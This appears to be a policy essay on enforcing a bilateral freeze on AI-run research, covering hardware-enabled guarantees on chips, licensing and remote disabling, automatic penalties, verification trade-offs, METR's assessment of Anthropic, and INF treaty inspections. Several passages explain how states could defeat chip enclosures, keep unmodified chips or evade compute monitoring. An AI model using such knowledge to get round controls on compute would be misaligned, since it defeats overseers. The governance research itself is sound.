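The International Space Station comes fairly close to a system that neither side can run alone. The American segment supplies much of the electricity, and its gyroscopes normally control the station's orientation. The Russian segment has engines that raise the orbit and help control orientation when the gyroscopes reach their limits. Crews have lived aboard since November 2000.

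On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the head of its space agency, Dmitry Rogozin, asked who would save the International Space Station from an uncontrolled fall if cooperation ended. In July, his successor, Yuri Borisov, said Russia would leave the station after 2024, but that same month NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's crew members. An American flew on a Russian spacecraft in September and a Russian flew on an American one in October. In April 2023, NASA announced that Russia would stay until at least 2028.

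Mutual dependence probably helped to keep the International Space Station running while relations between the US and Russia collapsed. But neither country stood to gain much by wrecking the station, whereas a state that broke an AI freeze might gain a great deal. The partnership also didn't prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The US had never threatened to end the partnership if Russia attacked, and carrying out such a threat would have endangered the American segment of the station. A joint data centre would support a freeze only if both states expected a breach of the freeze to shut the centre down.

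### Russian gas

Many European politicians had hoped that energy trade would make Russia more cautious. In 2021, the European Union bought more than 150 billion cubic metres of gas from Russia, about 45 percent of its gas imports. Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, and its European partners had also spent about $11 billion on Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline to Germany. Gazprom finished it in September 2021, but the money spent on it did not stop Russia from launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Germany had suspended its approval of the project two days earlier, and the pipeline never carried commercial gas.

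The EU could not quickly give up the gas it was already buying, and it did not ban pipeline imports in 2022. Russia itself cut supplies, stopping deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria in April, reducing flows through the older Nord Stream 1 pipeline in June and halting them by early September. European gas prices rose from about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to briefly above €300 in August 2022, which helped offset Russia's lost sales.

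Russia's losses came later. By 2023, the EU's imports of Russian gas had fallen to about 43 billion cubic metres, and Gazprom reported its first annual loss in more than two decades. Losses that reach the offender only after the victim has suffered are a poor deterrent, even if the offender loses more in the end.

The trade could also continue during the conflict it was supposed to prevent. Russian gas kept flowing to Europe through Ukraine until January 1, 2025, nearly three years into the full-scale war. Russia earned money from the sales, Ukraine collected transit fees, and several European customers still wanted the gas.

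Russia's gas sales, like its frozen reserves, were never a pledge, so the case is only weak evidence against a penalty written into a treaty. It gives drafters more reason to worry about whether the victim can carry out the threat without too much harm to itself. If cutting B off from the joint site also cut off A's hospitals, A might wait months before acting.

### What if a state builds a substitute?

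A state that notices its dependence will try to reduce it. In the earlier example, B would lose 125 by giving up a site that took two and a half years to replace. If it began building a replacement a year before the breach, it would lose only 75, which is less than the 100 it would gain by cheating.

China's response to chip controls supports this objection. Tan reports that Beijing has pushed its technology companies towards Chinese chips, which weakens American leverage. When the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, China was approving imports case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes a market that Chinese suppliers were already taking over. Europe also moved quickly after Russia cut its gas. Germany opened its first liquefied gas terminal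 in December 2022, less than ten months after the invasion.

One reply is that some substitutes take much longer. After retiring the space shuttle in 2011, the US depended on Russian spacecraft to carry its astronauts. NASA ordered American replacements in September 2014, and the first carried a crew in May 2020. Leading chip factories may be even harder to replace. A five-year dependence could cover the wait for the trigger and the first part of the freeze, although AI that speeds up research may also speed up the search for substitutes.

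A large substitute is also hard to build unnoticed, so the other side may have time to respond before the trigger, though a small site full of hidden chips would be much harder to find. The treaty could restrict substitutes directly, as rival companies have sometimes done. Williamson describes a Canadian exchange in which Imperial Oil supplied Shell in the Maritime provinces and received fuel from Shell in Montreal. When they renewed the deal in the early 1970s, Imperial restricted Shell's purchases from other suppliers in the region and demanded a higher price if Shell grew faster than normal. Canadian investigators saw these terms as a restraint on competition. Governments would probably resent similar limits on their chip industries.

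The two sides can also give each other less reason to look for substitutes. B is more likely to keep using a joint site if it is cheap and reliable than if A threatens to close it in every trade dispute. A would therefore have to give up some bargaining power in everyday disputes to preserve the threat it needs at the trigger.

If B builds a replacement anyway and A does not, B can stop A's work while losing little itself. A would therefore want the right to move its own work off the joint site as B came to depend on the site less, even though each move would leave both states with less to lose from a breach.

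## Installing enforcement hardware before the trigger

At a joint data centre, someone in A's government still has to decide to withhold the key when B breaks the freeze. A and B could settle enforcement in advance by building the freeze into their chips. The chips would run normally until the trigger fired, then stop doing the forbidden work, whoever was in office.

Designing and fitting the hardware is a sunk cost, and any extra running cost is an installment. If the hardware shuts down a state's chips after a breach, the lost computing is a tied-hands cost. At its strongest, the hardware would be a foreclosure guarantee, because the state would have no working chips with which to break its promise. Patell and Guest think such a guarantee would completely reassure a rival that was confident in it, but they consider that confidence very hard to achieve.

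### Making the freeze the default

A chip cannot detect that AI now does 80 percent of the research at a company. People have to certify that the trigger has been met and send the result to the chips, and an owner who wants to keep going can block a message ordering the chips to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable off-switch is a permission that expires.

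A and B could use expiring permissions like this:

1. The factory loads every chip with ordinary rules, which allow all work, and with freeze rules.
2. Each month, both governments sign a digital statement that the trigger has not fired. Chips that receive it follow the ordinary rules for another month.
3. When the trigger fires, the governments stop signing. The last statement expires and the chips switch to the freeze rules.
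4. The chips return to the ordinary rules only if both governments sign again.

Under an ordinary treaty, a government that does nothing at the trigger carries on with its research. Here, doing nothing freezes it.

The freeze rules would have to be cruder than the treaty. Petrie and colleagues point out that hardware can separate permitted from forbidden work only if the computations differ technically. Writing code for a bank involves much the same computation as writing code for a model's own successor, so chips probably couldn't enforce a limit on "AI-run research" itself, though they could cap the computation used to train any one model.

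Petrie and colleagues also describe fallback rules under which chips can always work in small clusters and can always run models the authorities have approved. If A and B used these rules as their freeze, hospitals and banks would keep their AI services and nobody could train a large new model. But approved models could still write code and plan experiments, so some of the research would continue.

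### Licences, cluster limits and remote disabling

A licence is a digital message that lets a chip do a set amount of work. The issuer signs it with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public key stored in its circuits. If the signature is valid, the chip adds that amount to its allowance. The allowance runs down as the chip works, and the chip stops when none is left.

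*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each controlling a circuit the chip needs. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100, although Ansari suspects that properly protected blocks would need to be larger. Another scheme would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence.

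The licence issuer can disable a particular owner's chips by not renewing their licences. A chip can also be designed to stop working unless it can show that it is in a permitted country. To do this, it exchanges signals with a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the two are close together. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

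Another kind of limit applies to the connections between chips. Training a leading model normally takes thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly. One proposal would allow this only within an approved group of chips and limit connections outside the group to less than one gigabyte a second, compared with about 900 for the H100's fast links.

However, developers are learning to train models with much less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. A limit on linking would also do little to stop a developer from running thousands of AI researchers on separate small clusters, which is a large part of what A and B want to restrain.

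### The flexHEG

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would combine these functions in one programmable device. Its guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. A secure enclosure surrounds both the processor and the chip and protects them from interference.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 10,000 flexHEG chips under a cap on training compute.

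1. The developer declares which chips will work together, and the guarantee processors check that the rules allow the group.
2. Each processor encrypts the data leaving its chip so that only other chips in the group can read it.
3. Each processor counts its chip's operations and attaches a signed receipt to the results it passes on.
4. The processors add up the receipts. If the next step would take the total over the cap, they block it.

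An outsider learns only that the total stayed below the cap, not how the model works. If sensors in the enclosure detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely.

Owners could also make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, in which an owner puts its chips under a rule for a fixed period, cannot lift the rule early, and can prove this to others. If each state promised to renew well before the period ended, a missed renewal would give the other some warning. A and B could take turns binding a tenth of their chips, so that neither had to bind all its chips before the other bound any.

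### Who would hold the keys

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie propose a small set of "approvers", probably major states, whose public keys go into each device during assembly. Every approver must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, so owners can't keep an old version indefinitely. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the old one.

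Requiring a majority is awkward when A and B are the only parties, because a majority of two is both of them. If both must sign an extension, either can freeze all the chips at any time by refusing, perhaps to win a trade dispute, though it would freeze its own as well. If one signature is enough, A can keep extending the permission for its own chips after the trigger has fired, and B can do the same, so the freeze binds neither of them.

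They could add a third approver and let any two of the three extend. Aarne and Petrie warn that two approvers could then join forces to make demands of the third. Generous fallback rules would help more, because a state whose ordinary services kept running would be harder to blackmail.

A could also cheat by publicly signing a new, stricter version while secretly signing an extension of the old one. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and can't issue two that conflict. They leave the details to further research.

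They also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. This is usually a drawback, because governments may want to add restrictions as they learn about new risks, but it would suit A and B well. Their strictest rules would be in the chips from the first day, and later signatures would only relax them.

### What exists in 2026

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives the ratings for those that could enforce a freeze.

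| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 | What has been built |
|---|---|---|
| Licences that rely on chips' existing security | Near-term | H100 chips already check that their internal software is signed |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Near-term | H100 chips have security features that could support it |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires research and development | Circuit designs |
| flexHEG | Requires research and development | A prototype that measures a chip's power use |
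| Limits on linking, built into the chip | Speculative | Nothing |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | Nothing |

The prototype in Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) can help show what a chip has been doing, but it can't stop the chip.

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature, and joint approval is a clear example. Treaty drafters have still relied on these mechanisms. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include limits on connections between chips, four include kill switches and three include licences of the kind described above.

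Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, because developers may still be using the data centres of the late 2020s when much more powerful AI arrives. A company that began work when Ansari's study appeared would finish development in late 2027 at the earliest.

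### How long a fleet takes to change over

New hardware restrains a state only once it is in most of that state's chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Using Epoch AI data, they estimate that an old generation of chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work, or longer if growth in computing power slows.

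Suppose B has 100,000 chips when modified ones first go on sale. From then on, it buys only modified chips and retires 20,000 old ones a year.

| Years since modified chips went on sale | Old chips left | Old share if B's total stays at 100,000 | Old share if B's total doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 60,000 | 60% | 15% |
| 3 | 40,000 | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 20% | About 1% |

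At the trigger, B would need seven weeks to catch up with A if it used every chip. If the trigger fires in year two and B can use only its old chips, catching up would take about 12 weeks with the steady fleet and 47 with the growing one. A state planning to cheat would keep its old chips, so the treaty would need to make B surrender them on schedule. If B retired none, old chips would make up 25 percent of the growing fleet in year two.

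The table's timeline starts when modified chips go on sale, not when the states sign. If the trigger fires two years after signing and development takes the minimum of 18 months, B will have been buying modified chips for only six months, and between 64 and 90 percent of its fleet will still be old chips.

There are quicker routes. Chip companies could change the firmware, the low-level software inside existing chips, to require licences. Data centre operators could also replace the network card that connects each server to the rest of the cluster with one that acts as a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card promising because data travelling between servers passes through it and some operators already fit their own. But an owner could separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one, and firmware can be no more secure than the chip it runs on.

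A and B would probably have to start with these weaker versions and replace them as better ones became available. If they waited for the full flexHEG before signing, the trigger might well fire first.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident?

Ansari argues that demanding tamper-proof hardware sets the wrong standard because it treats all attackers alike, and divides them into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting will mostly look for weaknesses in software. Well-funded groups outside government can attempt some physical attacks. States have specialist laboratories and can probably defeat the protection on an individual chip.

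Ansari says that for the first two tiers, cheating only has to cost more than complying. For states, it is enough that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find, which is roughly how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards nuclear material. Attacking thousands of chips one by one would be very expensive for a state. Ansari is more worried that a state might plant a flaw in every chip during design or manufacture.

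Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence for the narrower purpose of checking what chips have already done, when a slow response is good enough. They think a promise about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can remove the rules.

Petrie and Aarne's standard seems right for a deferred commitment. Evidence deters a state that hopes to cheat in secret, but not one that has decided to break out openly. Tamper-evident hardware would reliably alert A and B to tampering, but it would not guarantee foreclosure, so somebody would still have to impose a penalty.

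The stronger standard may not be achievable yet. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and say that the effort needed to defeat each one is hard to estimate. The length of the delay depends on that effort. If B's specialists could defeat 100 single-chip enclosures a day, freeing 100,000 chips would take them nearly three years, far longer than the breakout the chips were meant to speed up. If each enclosure held a rack of 72 chips and took as long to defeat as a single-chip one, they would need two weeks. Large enclosures are quicker to design and install, so the first ones available to A and B may delay a breakout the least.

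### When the lock protects the cheater

If A secretly frees its own chips, the hardware will go on restraining B. Aarne and Petrie therefore suspect that an agreement based on checking without locks would usually be more stable. B could then resume its research on the day it discovered A's breach, whereas with locks it might need months to free its chips. If that took three months and A was working at five times the old pace, A would make as much progress as it once made in 15 months.

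If A cheated under the two-signature scheme, it could also block B's response by refusing to sign any change to the rules. To prevent this, the treaty would have to let a third party release B's chips after a finding of breach, but that third party would then have the power to end the freeze.

Aarne and Petrie see one case in which locks would clearly be better, where a breach could bring decisive advantage before anyone had time to respond. In 2025 they thought the breach would have to succeed within hours or so, which they didn't find very plausible. In the running example, A's rival needs seven weeks, which leaves time to react if someone detects the breach early. As research speeds up, a breach would take less time to succeed, so the argument for locks gets stronger.

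### Automatic penalties and false alarms

Hardware could also punish a breach without waiting for a government to act. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation. If credible evidence shows that a state has broken its promise, a mechanism locks or destroys some of that state's key assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. They compare it to a deposit that the mechanism itself holds.

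Patell and Guest had a military first strike in mind, which is easier to recognise than a breach of a research freeze. A and B would need people to certify that the trigger had fired and, later, that one country had broken the freeze. Either government could certify the trigger by declining to sign the monthly statement. A false alarm would stop both countries' research, which gives each some reason to be careful, although the country that was behind might welcome the pause.

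As with the seizure of chips held abroad, neither government can be trusted to certify a breach. A multinational panel would be fairer but slower. Patell and Guest note that the larger the penalty, the more certain a state will want to be that its rival can't fake the evidence.

The cost of a mistake depends mostly on whether the penalty is reversible. Suppose A's chips earn 80 a year and the system wrongly flags A for a violation once every ten years.

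| Penalty | Cost of one false alarm | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One-month lock | About 7 | 0.7 |
| Destruction of chips that take two years to replace | 160 | 16 |

A one-month lock wouldn't deter a state that expected to gain 100 from cheating. But the lock could continue until inspectors cleared the accused state. An innocent state would then lose a month's earnings, while a guilty one would lose much more. The inspectors would need access to the suspected sites, and the lock would stay in place if the state refused.

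Patell and Guest don't settle whether anyone should be able to stop the penalty once it has begun. A veto might let a powerful offender escape, but without one, a faulty signal could lead to disaster. The accused clearly can't have the veto, and an accuser with sole power to lift the penalty might use that power for blackmail. Letting the panel stop the penalty by vote seems the least bad choice, provided the penalty continues if the panel deadlocks.

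Patell and Guest see a structural precedent in the Iran deal. Britain, France and Germany started the deal's automatic procedure for restoring UN sanctions in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them. States can ignore a legal penalty in this way, but disputing the procedure wouldn't restart a locked chip. A wrongful penalty would also be much harder to escape if hardware enforced it.

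### Moving to chips without the mechanism

These mechanisms restrain only the chips that contain them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make chips could leave the agreement by resuming production of unmodified ones, so even rules enforced in hardware can't bind everyone permanently. A state willing to break the freeze openly wouldn't need to defeat any enclosures if it had enough unmodified chips.

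Koopmanschap and Barten answer that leaving in this way would be gradual, giving others time to react. They add that governments can track new chips from the factory to the data centre because so few companies make them. Old chips are harder to track, but governments could count them, recall some and fit others with added hardware. A cheat would then be limited to the chips that stayed hidden.

A and B could also make the two kinds of chip depend on each other. Patell and Guest suggest that if inspectors caught a state building AI systems outside the scheme, the penalty should fall on the systems inside it. A state would then lose the use of its modified chips as soon as others discovered its unmodified ones. Aarne and Petrie mention that governments could divide up the chip supply chain so that no country or bloc could produce advanced chips alone.

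This answer depends on chipmaking staying concentrated, and China is investing heavily so that it no longer needs foreign suppliers. Ansari warns that engineers need about as many years to develop such hardware as governments have left to insist on it. Unmodified chips may be scarce enough for an agreement signed in 2027 to work, but too common for one signed in 2035.

### Who would accept a chip that others can switch off?

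Governments have already quarrelled over remote shutdown features that AI chips may not have. In May 2025, US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to verify their location. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American proposals, along with claims by US experts that tracking and remote shutdown were mature technologies.

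Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that adding them would help hackers. In December, the company said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. China's case-by-case approval of H200 imports may reflect the same suspicion, or just a wish to support Chinese chipmakers.

A hardware freeze would require something very close to the feature that China suspected in Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia denied. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving a few producers, above all the United States, the power to disable those chips. That power would exceed the IAEA's, since the agency can inspect reactors but can't shut them down.

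Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to make the hardware acceptable to rivals. The designs could be public. Each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, with both in every device, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be strong. They wouldn't have each bloc build the other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in the licensing system could let the maker shut down its rival. In their illustration, duplicate parts raise the extra cost of the security from 5 to 10 percent.

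Random testing would help catch sabotage at the factory. If inspectors took apart one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and a more than 99 percent chance for a batch of 5,000. This assumes they would recognise a compromised device.

Some protections against abuse would also weaken the freeze. For example, chips could accept a licence from any one of several governments, so that A alone couldn't shut down B's chips. But then a government friendly to B could keep them running after the trigger by licensing them.

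The dispute so far has been about chips that one country sells to another. A mutual freeze would also have to cover the chips A makes for itself, including those in its most secret data centres, and B would want to inspect them there. A state that favours putting off-switches in the chips it exports may be much less willing to accept them in the chips it uses itself.

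## Opening up early at a cost

A government that refuses to put off-switches in its own chips might still be willing to show a rival how many chips it has, where they are and what they are doing, before any agreement requires it.

Each of these disclosures has a drawback. B can learn from a list of A's chips how much computing power A would have in a race, and from the addresses of the data centres where to send missiles or saboteurs. Figures on research automation show how far ahead A is, and perhaps which kinds of AI-run research work best. A full record of safety tests would include the tricks that got past A's safeguards, and others could then use them.

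A can't take back what it has revealed, so the cost is sunk, and a state that expects a large prize for cheating may be willing to give up more secrets than an honest one. Part of the cost fades because faster research soon makes the revealed methods outdated, but B's information also goes out of date. Keeping it current is an installment cost, and A can stop providing updates.

### A baseline for noticing later changes

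Early disclosure also gives B a baseline, which deters a later breach more than A's loss of secrets does. Suppose A has a million chips and, without disclosure, B's intelligence services can estimate that number only to within 20 percent. A could add nearly 200,000 chips without B being sure that the number had changed.

If A lets B count the chips at signing, B only has to estimate what A buys and retires afterwards. Suppose A buys 300,000 chips over the next year and retires none. If B's estimate of those purchases is also accurate to within 20 percent, A can hide only about 60,000 chips. Similarly, if B knows how A normally divides its chips between research and customers, B can ask questions when customer traffic falls but electricity use doesn't.

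A better chance of detection reduces the penalty needed to deter cheating. In the earlier arithmetic, raising the chance of a response from 50 to 75 percent cut that penalty from 200 to 133. The chip count should happen long before the trigger, while A has had little time or reason to hide anything. If A hides 100,000 chips on the first day, it has to keep its story consistent with the manufacturers' sales records for years.

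### Why arms control is rare

The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could save much of that by agreeing to limits and letting each other check compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom do so because checking reveals too much. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. They call this the transparency requirement. The inspecting state also must not learn so much that it would rather attack or race than keep the deal, which is the security requirement.

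A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements can conflict. A inspects B. Each month, B can spend 2 on secret work that has a 20 percent chance of success. Compared with having no deal, success is worth 100 to B and the deal is worth 30. B loses the deal if A detects the work or if the work succeeds, because A will see the result.

A month of cheating is therefore worth 20 − 2 = 18 to B on average, before counting the lost deal. If A detects unsuccessful work with probability τ, B expects to lose 30 × (0.2 + 0.8τ). This loss reaches 18 at τ = 0.5, so A's inspections must detect unsuccessful work at least half the time to deter cheating.

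Suppose the deal is worth 20 to A, and inspections of that quality would teach A things worth 16 in a renewed race. A will keep the deal. As the trigger approaches, successful cheating becomes worth 120 to B, and A has to detect two thirds of unsuccessful cheating. If inspections that thorough would teach A things worth 22, A would do better to drop the deal and use what it had learned. B can foresee this, so it will refuse to admit the inspectors.

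Coe and Vaynman also show that without this trade-off, some level of monitoring would support a deal no matter how strong the temptation to cheat. This is encouraging for an AI freeze, where the temptation may be enormous. But the result requires inspectors who can be almost certain whether a state is cheating and who rarely accuse an honest one, and nobody can yet inspect computation that well.

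Their historical cases illustrate both requirements. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since spies could easily count ships that took years to build in open yards. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want France to find out. A state that is further behind in AI than its rival thinks may have the same reason to refuse inspections.

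Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that refuses inspectors access to a data centre may likewise be protecting something unrelated to cheating.

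### What inspectors could learn about AI

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the restricted activity looks like a civilian one and takes place near other secrets. Satellites can find large data centres, as they can battleships. But outsiders can't see what the chips are doing, and the same machines hold model weights, training methods and customers' data. Harack and colleagues conclude that satellites and spies can reveal the broad shape of a rival's computing and power supply but little about its computations. They call the trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

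Leaked methods would also make the freeze easier to break. If B's inspectors learned methods that would have taken B two months to discover at the old pace, B would need about five weeks to catch up at the trigger instead of seven.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

An AI company has already accepted a close inspection, though by an American evaluator rather than a foreign rival. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

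METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A treaty body would want much the same information to judge how close a trigger was to being met.

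METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. This resembles a remedy that Coe and Vaynman suggest, in which a third party sees the secrets and reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides have to trust the third party. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A foreign government would probably want an evaluator that would risk less by criticising the company.

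The public version of a figure can also leave out doubts that matter for a trigger. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. If a treaty had set its trigger at a doubling of research speed, the public report would have suggested that the trigger had not been met, while officials with the private version would have been much less sure.

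METR raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion. A and B would need a similar measurement for their freeze, which limits the compute developers give to AI-run research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself), supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might get the evidence to Washington, but China can't subpoena an American company.

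### Five ways to open up

A and B could begin with disclosures that do them little harm and move on to more revealing ones. The order below is approximate, since the harm depends on what each state most wants to hide.

| Step | What the other side learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Chip numbers, sites and reported automation figures | Anything the state leaves out |
| Joint tests | How a particular model behaves | Newer models and how the developer built them |
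| Meters outside the chip | Whether recorded work follows agreed rules | The contents of the work, and all work at unmetered sites |
| Resident evaluators | Internal data, plans and staff opinions | Whatever the host withholds |
| A fully verifiable data centre | Whether all the work at one site follows the rules | Work everywhere else |

**Declarations.** IFP wants AI companies to publish information about trends in research automation, and wants Congress to require them to disclose how they manage the risks. The information about trends would help a foreign government establish a baseline. But if American companies publish it unconditionally, Washington can't offer it to Beijing in return for similar information from China.

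Specialists from both countries could run the same safety tests on a model and compare results. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, if they can tolerate the chance of misuse. A state could limit that chance by supplying an older model, but its rival would learn little about the newest one. IFP recommends using the US dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and a joint test would be a modest way to start.

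**Meters outside the chip.** A meter can check work without showing it to the other side. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, describes a system that operators could add to existing data centres:

1. Devices called network taps record the data moving between A's servers and compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each record.
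2. B receives the fingerprints, while A keeps the records.
3. B later chooses a random sample, and A loads those records into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility.
4. These computers repeat the work, check it against the fingerprints and release only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether A used an approved model.

Sampling can work well because a state that wants to cheat secretly fails if it is caught even once. If A ran 1,000 forbidden jobs and B audited one recorded job in 200, B would have a better than 99 percent chance of selecting at least one forbidden job. Unlike the locks in the previous section, the taps can't stop the work. They also give B no information about chips at a site A has hidden.

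Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and to take weeks or months to install. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, and judge that states can't verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. The timelines may differ partly because installing a finished system is different from persuading two hostile governments to trust it. Cankaya presents the design as a draft and asks specialists to find its faults.

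A software fault or cosmic ray could also cause a check to fail. Cankaya would have the two states agree beforehand on a series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or cheating. A malfunction might therefore force an honest state to reveal more than it had planned.

Evaluators who work inside a company can learn things that meters don't record. For example, Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon contribute autonomously to the most important parts of model training. A similar remark could warn B that the trigger was near. But A can't erase what evaluators remember, and B's own evaluators would take that knowledge home. A would find it easier to accept evaluators from a third country, but B would have to trust them.

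IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium to build and test verification technology. Industry would lead it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body which IFP says should have a budget of at least $84 million a year. The consortium would provide test hardware to government, companies and nonprofits, run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

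Such a site would let engineers find false alarms before a treaty depended on the equipment. The disclosure would be a sacrifice for A, which would have to open the hardware and the building to rivals' scrutiny. If A put only 2 percent of its chips there, B would learn almost nothing about the other 98 percent. IFP favours measures that are worthwhile even if automated research proves harmless. That makes them easier to adopt, but China can infer little about American intentions from something the US would have wanted anyway.

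### The missile inspections of 1988 to 2001

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best-known case of rivals opening sensitive sites to each other. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the US proposed inspections at any place and time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials later decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

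Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union took several smaller steps. It stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and did not resume for about 19 months, although the US continued testing. In July 1986 it let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near its main test site in Kazakhstan. That September, in Stockholm, it accepted up to three foreign inspections of military activities on its territory each year.

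Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders had come to believe that secrecy was mostly hiding the military's waste and incompetence. The US also narrowed its demands. A factory at Votkinsk made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could distinguish them without revealing the SS-25's technical details. Cankaya's isolated computers would work similarly for AI, revealing the answer to one agreed question and keeping the rest secret.

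An American inspection official recalls in *Challenges for the 1990s* (National Academies Press) that inspectors had 60 days at the start of the treaty to visit 133 Soviet facilities and check the declared inventory as a baseline. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors on short-notice visits named the site only after entering the country, and the hosts then had nine hours to get them there.

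Each side also continuously monitored one of the other's factories. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes how thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to check vehicles leaving a missile plant. The Americans chose a factory in Votkinsk, which was then closed to foreigners.

The Soviet side gave up far more missiles, as figures in Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) show.

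| | United States | Soviet Union and successors |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles eliminated | 846 | 1,846 |
| Facilities open to the other side | 31 | 133 |
| Inspections carried out | 851 | 540 |

This was a major concession, but the main sacrifice may have been the missiles rather than the inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that the inspections became acceptable once both governments judged that they would reveal little of military importance. A similar AI agreement might need a form of openness that gives away little, to make checking possible, and a separate sacrifice to show good faith.

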